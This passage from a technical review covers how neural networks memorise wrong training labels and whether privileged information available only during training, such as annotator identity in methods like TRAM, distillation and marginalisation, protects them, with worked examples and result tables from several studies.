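Du and colleagues then examined individual neurons. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this wrong answer normally responded strongly to sums totalling between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for this example fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Its responses to other sums became noisier but kept the same broad pattern. They call this an outlier heuristic, meaning that the model keeps the neuron's general function and makes an exception for one input.

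To check that such exceptions produced the wrong answers, they replaced the activations in the final model's feed-forward layers with those from a checkpoint saved before memorisation. The model's recall of the wrong answers fell sharply, and its accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%.

A second task shows that memorised wrong answers can depend partly on the rule they contradict. The questions combined two facts, as in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, a model has to work out who the mentor is and then find that person's crush. A model that had memorised a wrong answer could in principle give it without identifying the mentor. Du and colleagues found the directions that encoded the mentor's identity in the model's internal state and removed them. This substantially harmed recall of the memorised wrong answers, though less than it harmed correct answers to new questions.

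The study covers mostly small models and low noise, with 2% to 10% of answers wrong. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse as the noise rises, so the result explains why a few wrong labels do little harm but doesn't show that the same holds for many.

### Reading the features with a probe

Image networks have no known rule to recover, but researchers can test their hidden layers with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, call a probe's accuracy on new examples latent generalisation. If it is higher than the network's own accuracy on those examples, the layer holds information that the network's output does not use.

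The probes are built from the corrupted training labels alone. For each observed label, the simpler probe finds the main direction of the activations of all training examples with that label. It then assigns a new example to the class whose direction the example's activations follow most strongly. This probably works because photographs labelled "deer" still show deer more often than any other class, so the main direction reflects real deer. A second probe represents each class by several directions instead of one.

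Ketha and Ramaswamy trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image sets in all, with 20% to 80% of the labels redrawn at random. In most cases, the probes and the networks improved together early in training. The network's test accuracy then peaked and fell steeply, while probe accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. The features therefore deteriorated too, but less than the outputs. The size of this gap depends on the type of probe. Ordinary linear probes, which were trained to fit the noisy labels, did worse late in training, and in many layers their accuracy fell along with the network's.

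Ketha and Ramaswamy also used the simpler probe to repair the networks. They replaced the output layer's weights with the probe's directions and set the biases to zero, so that each network made the same predictions as the probe on its last hidden layer. This improved test accuracy in most cases without further training. In the networks for which they plotted it, accuracy on the observed training labels then levelled off near the share of correct labels, so the edited networks no longer reproduced most of the wrong ones.

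The improvement often faded when training continued on the same labels. In single runs with the replacement at epoch 40, many networks lost part of the gain over the next 60 epochs, and a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise ended up worse than it would have without the replacement.

There are two important exceptions. In ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested, the later layers gave no better accuracy than the network itself, so replacing the output weights did not help, and at lower noise it reduced accuracy. At 80% noise, the second probe did better on untrained networks than on trained ones in three of the seven combinations of network and dataset, so training had made those features less useful than the features from random weights.

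*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also reports that, in large networks, hidden layers were almost as informative after training with moderate noise as after training with correct labels. More information was lost between the hidden layer and the class scores. Training on fully random labels, however, left the hidden layers less informative than random features.

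In fine-tuned language models, the damage also lies mainly in the later layers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared models trained on clean and corrupted data layer by layer. Early layers stayed very similar, later ones generally differed more, and the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others, barely changed. The gap in probe accuracy was largest for sentiment classification with swapped labels, where performance also dropped most. This is evidence of harm to features, but the amount of harm is hard to estimate because two models can represent the same information differently, so low similarity need not mean that anything is missing. For question answering and translation, the paper used the logit lens, which passes each layer's output through the model's own output step and so cannot separate damaged features from a damaged output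 layer.

### Wasted capacity

The evidence that memorising wrong labels wastes capacity is indirect. In modular addition, networks trained with more wrong labels had fewer strongly periodic neurons, the kind that carry the rule. Test error was worst when a network was just large enough to fit every label, and it fell again as the networks grew. The researchers suggest that the rule and the exceptions compete more strongly when capacity is limited. In the two-fact task of Du and colleagues, a four-layer model answered only 68% of new questions correctly with 10% noise, and the model needed eight layers to learn both the rule and the exceptions.

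Removing neurons to get rid of memorisation only partly recovers the rule. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* ranked neurons by the largest contribution each could make to an answer, then kept the set that gave the best accuracy on clean held-out pairs. This helped, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering every neuron. Filtering only the kept neurons did not match filtering the whole network either, so the discarded neurons had carried part of the rule. Methods that reserve particular neurons for memorisation therefore cannot assume that a network will separate memorisation from the rule without being constrained to.

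There is therefore good evidence that memorising wrong labels damages a network's outputs. It damages features mainly in later layers and when label noise is high, and the capacity it takes up matters mainly in networks with little to spare. If adding an extra input gives better test accuracy than ordinary training, that does not show that the input protected the features, because fitting a new output layer to the memorised network might have achieved the same accuracy.

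## Extra inputs that exist only during training

Privileged information (PI) is any extra input that a model receives during training but not when people use it, such as the name of the person who labelled a photograph. PI can include the cause of a wrong label. If a careless annotator labelled a deer "cat", the annotator's name explains the mistake better than anything in the photograph. A new photograph has no annotator, so the finished classifier uses only the photograph.

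### From teachers' explanations to unreliable labels

The idea of training-only inputs predates its use against label noise. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) wanted to give learning machines what a teacher adds to the bare answers, such as explanations, comments and comparisons. Each training example becomes a triple (x, a, y) of ordinary input, privileged information (PI) and observed label, and the classifier must be a function of x only. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give the example of predicting the outcome of an operation beforehand. Hospital records of past patients include complications during and after surgery, which could help in training but aren't known before the operation.

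The original theory concerns support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and a margin on either side. An example that falls short of the margin has a positive "slack", the amount by which it misses. If a boundary can separate the training data without errors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Otherwise it shrinks only as 1/√n, so a bound that takes 320 examples to reach in the first case takes roughly 100,000 in the second. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that the rate is slower because the machine must estimate a slack for every example as well as the boundary. A teacher who supplied the correct slacks would restore the fast rate.

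Because no real teacher knows the slacks, SVM+ estimates each one as a function of the privileged information and drops that function after training. Garg (2013) adds in *COS 511*, notes on a lecture by Vapnik, that the function should come from a simple family that can still reproduce the correct slacks.

A mislabelled example usually lies on the wrong side of the best boundary and has a large slack. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) study a version in which a function of the privileged information (PI) decides which training examples to ignore, and they mention crowdsourced labels as a possible use. They show that its worst-case error bound can beat the ordinary one only if the VC dimension of the PI functions is at most about 2.25 times that of the classifiers on the ordinary input. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of functions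 as the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way.

A function that can accept or reject each annotator separately has a VC dimension equal to the number of annotators. With thousands of annotators, that could easily exceed the limit for a simple classifier. The result rules out a guarantee, but the extra input may still help in practice.

### Explaining away a wrong label

In *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022), Collier, Jenatton and colleagues used privileged information (PI) to counter label noise in deep networks. They imagine an annotator who answers at random. A network that receives only the photographs can fit this annotator's wrong labels only by memorising them. If the network also receives the annotator's identity, it can learn that these labels carry no information about the photographs. Explaining away means attributing a wrong label to its cause, so that the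 network need not fit it using the ordinary input.

Their starting point is a lemma about entropy H and mutual information I:

if I(y; a | x) > 0, then H(y | x, a) < H(y | x).

If the privileged information (PI) helps predict the observed label beyond what the ordinary input reveals, knowing it lowers the uncertainty about that label.

Suppose that 70% of the labels in a two-class problem come from careful annotators who are always right, and 30% come from someone who flips a coin. The coin is wrong half the time, so 15% of all labels are wrong. Someone who can classify every photograph perfectly but doesn't know who labelled it faces an uncertainty of

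−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.61 bits.

Someone who also knows the annotator can predict the careful annotators' labels with certainty, but the coin-flipper's labels no better than chance. The average uncertainty is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 bits, so knowing the annotator removes about half the uncertainty.

The lemma is almost a definition, since mutual information is the difference between the two entropies. It concerns the observed label during training, and does not imply that a classifier will be better once the PI is removed.

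A deer photograph that the coin-flipper labelled "cat" shows how PI could help. A network without PI that has learned to recognise deer gives this photograph a probability of 0.85 for "deer", in line with the labels. Its residual for "deer" is 0.85, and the resulting update changes the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns the photograph into an internal representation. A network with PI can answer 0.5 for every photograph from this annotator. The residual is still 0.5, but as long as the output does not depend on the photograph, the derivative of the scores with respect to the extractor's weights is zero, so the wrong label leaves the features unchanged.

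This requires a network that can switch off the photograph's influence for some annotators. A network that only adds a fixed amount per annotator to each class score cannot do this. In their image experiments, Collier and colleagues combined the PI with the features using a small two-layer network, which can. The protection may not last, because a residual of 0.5 remains on every coin-flipped label, and a flexible network can still reduce it by memorising individual photographs.

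### Predicting without the extra input

A network trained on x and the PI a needs some way to work without a at test time. One family of methods estimates a from x, as *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) describes. This suits PI that x partly determines, but a photograph of a deer does not show who labelled it. Distillation, marginalisation and a two-headed network called TRAM avoid this problem.

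Distillation trains two networks in turn. The teacher receives x and a and learns to predict y. The student receives only x and minimises

(1 − λ) × loss on the observed label + λ × loss on the teacher's prediction,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing the teacher's scores by a "temperature" T before the softmax makes its predictions softer. In the example, a good teacher gives 0.5 for the coin-flipped deer. With λ = 0.5 and T = 1, the student's target for a deer wrongly labelled "cat" is then 0.25 for "deer" instead of 0, and for a deer that the coin labelled correctly it is 0.75 instead of 1. Over 100 deer photographs the targets for "deer" add up to 70 + 15 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.25 = 85, the same as without a teacher. Distillation makes the targets less erratic but leaves their average unchanged.

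Marginalisation trains one network on x and a and averages its predictions over the values that a might have taken:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), summed over a.

In the example this gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 for "deer". Since p(a | x) is unknown, Collier and colleagues approximate the sum by drawing PI values from the training set and running the network once for each. This assumes that the PI is unrelated to the input, which is false if, for example, specialists label the difficult photographs. It also takes a lot of computation, and in one experiment they averaged across 16,400 PI values.

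TRAM, short for "transfer and marginalize", is the method that Collier and colleagues propose. It puts two output parts, or heads, on one feature extractor φ. The PI head receives the features φ(x) and the PI, while the no-PI head receives only the features. Training minimises the average over the examples of

L(y, no-PI head(stop-gradient(φ(x)))) + β L(y, PI head(φ(x), a)),

where L is the cross-entropy loss and β a positive constant. The stop-gradient operation passes the features forward unchanged but treats them as constants when the training procedure computes derivatives. Each loss therefore changes only some of the weights:

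| Part of the network | Input | Does the no-PI loss change it? | Does the PI loss change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | x | No | Yes |
| PI head | φ(x) and a | No | Yes |
| No-PI head | φ(x) | Yes | No |

Since no weight receives gradients from both losses, β only rescales the step size for the extractor and the PI head, and Collier and colleagues set it to 1. Predictions use only the extractor and the no-PI head, so they take the same amount of computation as with an ordinary network.

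The no-PI head trains on the same wrong labels as any other classifier. The average p(y | x) has the lowest expected cross-entropy of any predictor that receives only x, so the head learns to approximate what marginalisation computes. It is protected because it cannot reshape the features to fit individual wrong labels. The method therefore depends on the PI head producing better features than ordinary training would. Pi-DUAL, a later method, goes further by modelling the noise with a separate network.

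### What the theory guarantees

Collier and colleagues prove that PI can help in one setting, linear regression. The target is

y = x·w + a·v + ε,

where ε is random noise with variance σ². The PI a follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ(x) and covariance may depend on x. They compare ordinary least squares on x alone with least squares on x and a together, which at prediction time replaces the missing a by its mean μ(x). With n examples and d ordinary features, using the PI gives a lower expected error exactly when

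B + (σ²d + V)/n > σ²k/n.

B is the mean square of the part of the PI's expected contribution that no linear function of x can reproduce. V measures how much random variation in the PI disturbs the fit on x alone, and k is the effective number of coefficients that the joint regression estimates.

Suppose we have 1,000 examples, ten ordinary features and noise of variance 1. One privileged feature, a, has mean zero, is unrelated to x and contributes variance 4. Then B is 0, V is 10 × 4 = 40 and k is very close to 10. The avoidable error is 50/1,000 = 0.05 without PI and about 0.01 with it, because the joint regression attributes the extra variation to a and so estimates the effect of x more precisely. With 100,000 examples the errors would be 0.0005 and 0.0001, and the advantage would hardly matter.

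The analysis makes strong assumptions. The model is linear, certain matrices are invertible, and the joint regression is given μ(x) exactly. If μ is a nonlinear function of x, the joint regression has a useful input at prediction time that the ordinary one lacks, so the advantage that B measures does not come only from training with PI. The equation also does not describe an annotator who labels at random, because those labels are unrelated to x, whereas the equation only adds a term to the correct relationship.

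The result doesn't carry over to distillation either. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) calculate that, for a linear model with unrelated ordinary and privileged features, the student's error is slightly higher than with no privileged information. In the example above, both errors are about 0.05, because the student imitates predictions that still contain the variation due to a.

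### The sine-curve experiment and its rerun

To test the idea in a small nonlinear network, Collier and colleagues generated 2,500 points with x between 0 and 1 and

y = (1 − a) sin(2πx) + a v + ε.

The privileged input a is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. When a is 1, the label is v plus the small noise ε, where v is a random number between −1 and 1 that is unrelated to x. One network received a during training and the other did not. Both used the same feature extractor, with layers of 64 units, and trained for 10 epochs. The features were then frozen, and a linear output layer was fitted to each set.

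The features learned with PI gave a nearly perfect fit to the average of y at each x, and the other features gave a much worse one. In a two-class version with 20,000 points, a classifier built on the features learned with PI agreed with the best possible classifier 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for one built on the other features.

Provodin and colleagues reran the regression for longer. After 200 epochs the network without PI had caught up, and the two fitted curves were practically the same. They found the same for different numbers of training points, so PI did not let the network learn from fewer examples. However, TRAM generally reached its best fit sooner.

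TRAM performed identically when it was retrained with zeros in place of the privileged information (PI), a. The PI head then had no information about which labels were random, so the faster learning must have come from the design of the network. The PI head in this version has an additional hidden layer, so the feature extractor learns as part of a deeper network.

Provodin and colleagues also object to the phrase "explaining away". At any x, 70% of the labels average sin(2πx) and 30% average zero, so the overall average is 0.7 sin(2πx). Both methods converge to this average, not to the noise-free sin(2πx), so at x = 0.25 they predict 0.7 where the true value is 1. Collier and colleagues intended the no-PI head to learn the average, so it does what they designed it to do, but it doesn't recover the clean function. The PI head's prediction for a = 0 does estimate sin(2πx), but using it requires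 knowing which PI value marks a reliable label, and with real annotators people often don't know this.

In classification, the average gives the right class as long as the true label remains the most common one among similar examples, which is also a condition for networks to learn correct labels first. For example, the curve 0.7 sin(2πx) is positive exactly where sin(2πx) is, so a classifier that only needs the sign makes no mistakes. Likewise, a probability of 0.85 for "deer" gives the same prediction as 1.0.

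Averaging over annotators gives some inputs the wrong sign when the errors are too biased toward one answer. If the unreliable annotator in the sine experiment always answered 1, the average would be 0.7 sin(2πx) + 0.3, which stays positive until sin(2πx) falls below −0.43. About 14% of inputs would then get the wrong sign, however good the features were. Provodin and colleagues included such a constant annotator in a set of two-class experiments. TRAM again learned faster, but with 10,000 points and 200 epochs it again ended at the same function as the network without PI, and that function differed from the noise-free one.

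The rerun is strong evidence against the original interpretation of this experiment, but weaker evidence about memorisation, because neither network seems to have memorised much. If the network without PI had fitted its roughly 750 random labels one by one, its curve would not have settled on the average. There was little damage from memorisation for the PI to prevent, so the experiment mainly measures how fast the two designs learn a smooth curve.

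### Reruns of distillation

Provodin and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments that seemed to show that PI helps through distillation. In one, the ordinary input had 50 features and the PI was each example's exact distance from the true boundary between the classes. Distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 training examples and from 94% to 95% with 1,000, but left it at 95% with 2,000. The benefit was real, but it required a small sample and PI of a quality nobody could expect in practice.

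In an MNIST experiment, the teacher was trained on full 28 × 28 pixel images and the student on images reduced to 7 × 7. The student outperformed an ordinary network at 50 epochs, where the original experiment stopped, but this advantage soon disappeared with more training. Since the student needs a teacher already trained for 50 epochs, the fair comparison would have been with an ordinary network trained for 100 epochs.

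In another experiment, on predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, the code mistakenly divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, which pushed the student's targets towards zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher's predictions with zeros, the student matched its best performance.

### Results with recorded annotators

The strongest evidence for TRAM comes from data in which the PI describes how the labels arose. CIFAR-10H contains crowd workers' labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Most of these labels are right, so to get a higher share of wrong ones, Collier and colleagues kept all 41 annotators who agreed with the official label less than 85% of the time and added only 41 others. This left 16,400 labels, about 79% of them correct. The PI was the annotator's identity, their reaction time and the number of items they had already labelled.

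They also relabelled the ImageNet training set with 16 existing classifiers and a 17th "annotator" that picked one of the thousand classes at random. The random annotator supplied 10% of the labels, and 68.3% of all labels were correct. The PI was which model supplied the label and the probability it had assigned to that label. A third dataset, Civil Comments, is used to detect several kinds of toxic comment, and its PI records which identities (such as "female" or "Christian") a comment mentions. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

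| Training method | CIFAR-10H | Relabelled ImageNet | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PI | 67.0 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
| Marginalisation | 70.3 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 | 98.2 |
| Distillation, teacher without PI | 70.1 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| Distillation, teacher with PI | 70.2 | 72.7 | 97.8 |
| TRAM combined with distillation | 71.8 | 73.8 | 98.2 |

TRAM beat ordinary training on all three datasets, by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10H, where results varied by about 1.5 points from run to run, and by 0.8 on ImageNet, where they varied by 0.2. In distillation, a teacher trained without PI helped its student as much as a teacher trained with it, so nearly all of the gain came from distillation itself. On Civil Comments, the PI gives no information about labelling errors, yet TRAM still gained 0.4 points, which suggests that some of its benefit has another source.

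Refitting the output layer might have improved an ordinary network on ImageNet as much as PI did, since it helps some networks that have memorised wrong labels. To test this, Collier and colleagues froze the features and trained a new linear layer. The network without PI stayed at 71.7%, while the features learned with PI gave 72.7%, so training through the PI head produced better features on this dataset.

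The better features could still come from the extra head and not from what the PI contains. Training TRAM on ImageNet with zeros in place of the PI, as in the sine rerun, would test this directly, but neither study reports doing so. A partial substitute is a run in which Collier and colleagues removed one privileged feature, the labelling model's probability for its label, and kept only the model's identity. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, which was still higher than with ordinary training. The gain shrank when nearly the same design had less information, so the content of the PI probably matters here, although the differences are small.

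The two groups also disagree about a run with a quarter of the network's parameters, where TRAM reached 62.4% and ordinary training 62.1%. Collier and colleagues conclude that PI helps mainly when a network is large enough to fit wrong labels, since a smaller one averages them out. Provodin and colleagues suggest that the full-size network had not trained enough, which would give TRAM's faster learning an advantage. But if undertraining were the reason, the smaller network should have benefited more, because it fits the data less well. Capacity explains the result better, and it also accounts for the missing benefit in the sine experiment.

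On CIFAR-10H, TRAM also learned how reliable each annotator was, as explaining away requires, although its PI contained no measure of accuracy. Its average confidence in each annotator's labels rose almost linearly with how often that annotator agreed with the official labels. The network without PI was overconfident for unreliable annotators.

### Four datasets where PI did not help

Provodin and colleagues also tested TRAM and distillation on four real datasets. They trained small networks for 50 epochs, with ten random starting points per method. The last column shows results for a network that also receives the PI at test time, which indicates how much the PI could contribute. The rescaled AUROC runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking.

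| Dataset and task | Measure | PI | No PI | TRAM | Distillation | PI also at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers: will a shopper buy? | Rescaled AUROC | Clicks, adding to the cart | 63.13 | 62.89 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart Disease: does a survey respondent have it? | Rescaled AUROC | Social data such as age and income | 61.64 | 61.62 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| NASA-NEO: is an asteroid hazardous? | Accuracy | Some of the recorded features | 90.28 | 90.26 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
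| Smoker or Drinker: a patient's status | Accuracy | Some of the recorded features | 69.05 | 66.54 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

Neither method helped on any of the four datasets, although the PI was informative in all of them. TRAM did clearly worse on the last one. A possible reason is that the PI head could predict part of the label from the privileged features, so the feature extractor had less pressure to learn from the ordinary ones. Such a shortcut is useful when the label is wrong but harmful when it is right.

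None of the four kinds of PI concerns label errors. Clicks, age and the properties of an asteroid describe the case, not the person or process that labelled it. The survey answers on heart disease may contain mistakes, but a respondent's income does not indicate how they arose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that TRAM and distillation do not turn generally informative PI into better predictions, but it does not test whether PI about annotators protects a network from wrong labels.

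Privileged information (PI) about the example itself can help if the network learns to reconstruct it. In *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, Ding and Akoglu (2026) train networks on many synthetic tables to make predictions for new ones. Because software generates the tables, the recipe behind each one is available during training. Their network learns to estimate an encoding of the recipe from the table itself, and this estimate gradually replaces the true encoding during training. This network learned faster than one without PI and reached a lower final loss. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026), which studies privileged features that a quantum computer supplies, describes the same strategy and notes that it can work in principle when the ordinary input is enough to learn the privileged features. An annotator's identity can rarely be learned from the ordinary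 input. In computer vision, *Enhancing Object Detection with Privileged Information* (2026) describes the gains from two earlier attempts to locate objects using PI as marginal or limited.

### Estimating the value of PI before training

In the Repeat Buyers data, PI could have added ten points but added none. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the potential of PI, which is the improvement available to a model that always has it, from its realised value, which is the improvement that remains when the PI is no longer available. They use PAC-Bayesian theory, which considers a model drawn at random from some distribution and bounds its error on new data in terms of its training error and how far the distribution has moved from a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data.

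For models without privileged information (PI), Z is the average of exp(−λ × training error) over the prior, where λ sets how strongly the training data count. Z* is the same average for models that receive PI. The best bound with PI is tighter than the best bound without it exactly when log Z* is greater than log Z, and checking this does not require training either model.

Suppose there are two candidate models, equally likely under the prior, and λ is 10. Without PI their training errors are 0.3 and 0.4, so Z = ½(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.034. With PI the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, so Z* ≈ 0.193. The logarithms of Z and Z* differ by about 1.74. Removing the PI raises the training error by some amount D, averaged over the models in proportion to how well they fit. The bound is still better than without PI if 10 × D is less than 1.74, so D must be below about 0.17. These are upper bounds, so a model with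 a tighter bound can still have a higher error.

Bokov and colleagues tested the measure on two small problems. In one, the model had to estimate two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the PI was which cluster each point came from. Across different amounts of overlap, the difference in logarithms correlated at 0.911 with the improvement on new data.

The other problem involves label noise directly. Fifty points in a plane are classed by whether they lie inside or outside a circle, and the labels near the circle are unreliable. The PI is an imprecise measurement of each point's distance from the circle, and the model uses it to give less weight to labels near the circle. As Bokov and colleagues made the measurement less precise, the difference in logarithms and the gain in accuracy both shrank towards zero. The formal guarantees do not cover either test, because they require a bounded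 loss and both tests use an unbounded one. Z may also be difficult to compute for large networks.

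## Which extra inputs make a useful shortcut

TRAM improved on ordinary training when the privileged information (PI) recorded who had produced each label, but not when it described shoppers' clicks or the properties of asteroids. Those experiments also differed in their data, networks and training schedules, so they cannot show which property of the PI made the difference. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier et al., 2023) made a controlled comparison by training the same methods on the same images with four different types of PI, two of which nobody could have in practice.

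### Four image datasets

In each dataset, every image has an official label, treated as true, and one or more noisy labels. The networks trained on one noisy label per image. Crowd workers supplied the noisy labels for the three CIFAR datasets, two of which have several per image. Each of these two has a milder version, which uses one of the noisy labels at random, and a noisier version, which uses a wrong label whenever there is one.

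| Dataset | Correct labels, noisier version | Correct labels, milder version | PI | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 35.4% | 95.1% | Details of how each label arose, such as who gave it | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | 59.8% | 82.6% | Annotator identities and labelling times, averaged over batches of images | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 59.8% | none | The same kind of averages | 77.9% |
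| ImageNet-PI | 16.2% | 51.9% | The labelling model's confidence, size and test accuracy | 76.2% |

The two versions of CIFAR-10H differ so much because one mistaken annotator is enough to give an image a wrong label in the noisier version. CIFAR-10H covers only the test images of CIFAR-10, so the researchers trained on those and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training.

The PI in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N is much coarser. If a worker averaged three seconds per image over a batch, the careless and careful labels in that batch all get the same three-second value.

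The researchers made ImageNet-PI by using 16 pretrained networks as annotators. They divided the logarithms of each network's predicted probabilities by a random temperature, converted the results back to probabilities, and drew a label. The temperature averaged 10 in the noisier version and 2 in the milder one. At a temperature of 10, a class that was 9,000 times as probable as another becomes only about 2.5 times as probable, so most of the labels are wrong. The networks still confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, more often than dissimilar ones, such as a dog and a chair.

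The researchers trained every method for 90 epochs, using a Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional design, on the CIFAR images and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They held out between 1% and 4% of the noisy training set to choose the training settings and the best epoch. They then measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over five runs.

### Four inputs and their effects

Consider two photographs of deer, one labelled "deer" and one mislabelled "cat". The networks received one of these inputs alongside each photograph:

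- the original PI that comes with the dataset;
- an error bit, which marks the second photograph as mislabelled and the first as correct;
- the observed label itself, so "deer" for the first photograph and "cat" for the second;
- a "near-optimal" input, which contains the error bit and, for mislabelled examples only, the observed label. The second photograph comes with "cat" and the first with a string of zeros.

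The error bit and the near-optimal input require the true labels, so they are useful only for studying how the methods work. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the noisier versions. The marginalisation results are averages over about a thousand PI values.

| Dataset | Method | No PI | Original PI | Error bit | Observed label | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | TRAM | 55.0 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
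| CIFAR-10H | Marginalisation | 55.0 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 29.5 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10N | TRAM | 80.6 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10N | Marginalisation | 80.6 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 22.6 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | TRAM | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-100N | Marginalisation | 60.4 | 60.0 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet-PI | TRAM | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-PI | Marginalisation | 47.7 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 0.8 | 58.3 |

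The original PI helped on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, where it describes individual labels, and hardly at all where it consists of averages. The near-optimal input gave the best result in every row, and the observed label gave by far the worst. PI seems to help by more than showing which labels to distrust. The error bit shows this perfectly, so it should have won clearly if nothing else mattered, but it did slightly worse than the original PI with TRAM on CIFAR-10H and with marginalisation on ImageNet-PI. The gap on ImageNet-PI is only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The gap on CIFAR-10H is 1.6 points, somewhat more than the variation of about one point there.

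### Following the residuals

TRAM's feature extractor learns only through the PI head, so an example changes the features only if the PI head's prediction still differs from the example's label and depends on the photograph.

Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes. The PI head has learned to recognise deer but has not memorised any individual photograph. The table shows the best predictions it can make.

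| Extra input | Deer labelled "deer": probability of "deer" | Residual for "deer" | Deer labelled "cat": probability of "cat" | Residual for "cat" | Examples for which the head needs the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.04 | −0.96 | All |
| Error bit | 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.89 | All |
| Observed label | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | None |
| Near-optimal | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Correctly labelled ones |

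When the extra input is the observed label, the PI head only has to copy it. The residuals then vanish on correct and wrong labels alike, and the feature extractor stops learning while its weights are still close to their random starting values. TRAM's no-PI head, which uses these poor features, still reaches 38.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10H, well above the 10% from guessing, because even features from random weights contain some information about the class.

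Marginalisation does worse because it averages the PI head's predictions. If the head copies its extra input, that average is the same for every photograph, so accuracy falls to chance. By the last epoch, accuracy was exactly 10.0% on both ten-class datasets. The higher figures in the results table come from an earlier epoch, when the head presumably still made some use of the photographs.

With the near-optimal input, the PI head can fit "cat" for the mislabelled deer from the extra input alone, so this example soon stops affecting the features. The correctly labelled deer comes with zeros, so the head can fit it only by learning to recognise deer. In effect, the feature extractor trains on the correctly labelled examples. On CIFAR-10N this gave 92.0% accuracy with marginalisation, close to the 93.5% from training on true labels. On CIFAR-10H it leaves only about 3,400 training images, which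 helps to explain why accuracy stays well below 88.4%.

Marginalisation also beats TRAM here on every dataset. The network classifies the photograph when the drawn PI value comes from a correctly labelled example, and repeats the example's wrong label when the value comes from a mislabelled one. Suppose 40% of the PI values come from mislabelled examples, with their labels spread evenly over ten classes. If the network confidently recognises a new photograph as a deer, the average probability is 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 for "deer" and 0.04 for every other class. The wrong labels add the same small amount to each class, so they rarely change the answer. TRAM's no-PI head, by contrast, has to train on the wrong labels directly.

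With ten classes, the **error bit** shows that a label is wrong but not which wrong label it is. The head can rule out "deer" and divide the probability among the other nine classes, which leaves a residual of −0.89 on "cat", hardly smaller than without PI. Only memorising the photograph can remove this residual. Real errors are less evenly spread across the classes, so the head could guess somewhat better.

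The original PI of CIFAR-10H does not perfectly indicate which labels are wrong, but it has enough detail about each label for a network to memorise the wrong ones without using the photograph. A one-bit error signal has only two values, so a network cannot use it to distinguish one mislabelled deer from another.

### Fitting wrong labels on one head to spare the other

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking both of TRAM's heads during training on CIFAR-10H. For each head, they plotted accuracy, measured against the observed labels, on the correctly labelled examples and on the mislabelled ones. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples is that head's memorised fraction M.

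With the observed label as input, the PI head soon fitted every example, and the no-PI head learned slowly even from correct labels. With the near-optimal input, M rose fastest on the PI head and very slowly on the no-PI head. The no-PI head was also much more accurate on correctly labelled examples than with the other inputs. The original PI and the error bit gave results between these two. With the original PI, the PI head memorised wrong labels faster than with the error bit, and the no-PI head memorised them more slowly. A wrong label has less time to influence the features when the PI head fits it faster.

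Early stopping partly hides this difference because it ends training before the networks have memorised much. The next table shows TRAM's accuracy at the last epoch.

| Dataset | No PI | Original PI | Error bit | Observed label | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 42.6 | 59.2 | 46.5 | 39.9 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10N | 67.7 | 67.0 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 34.9 | 67.5 |
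| ImageNet-PI | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

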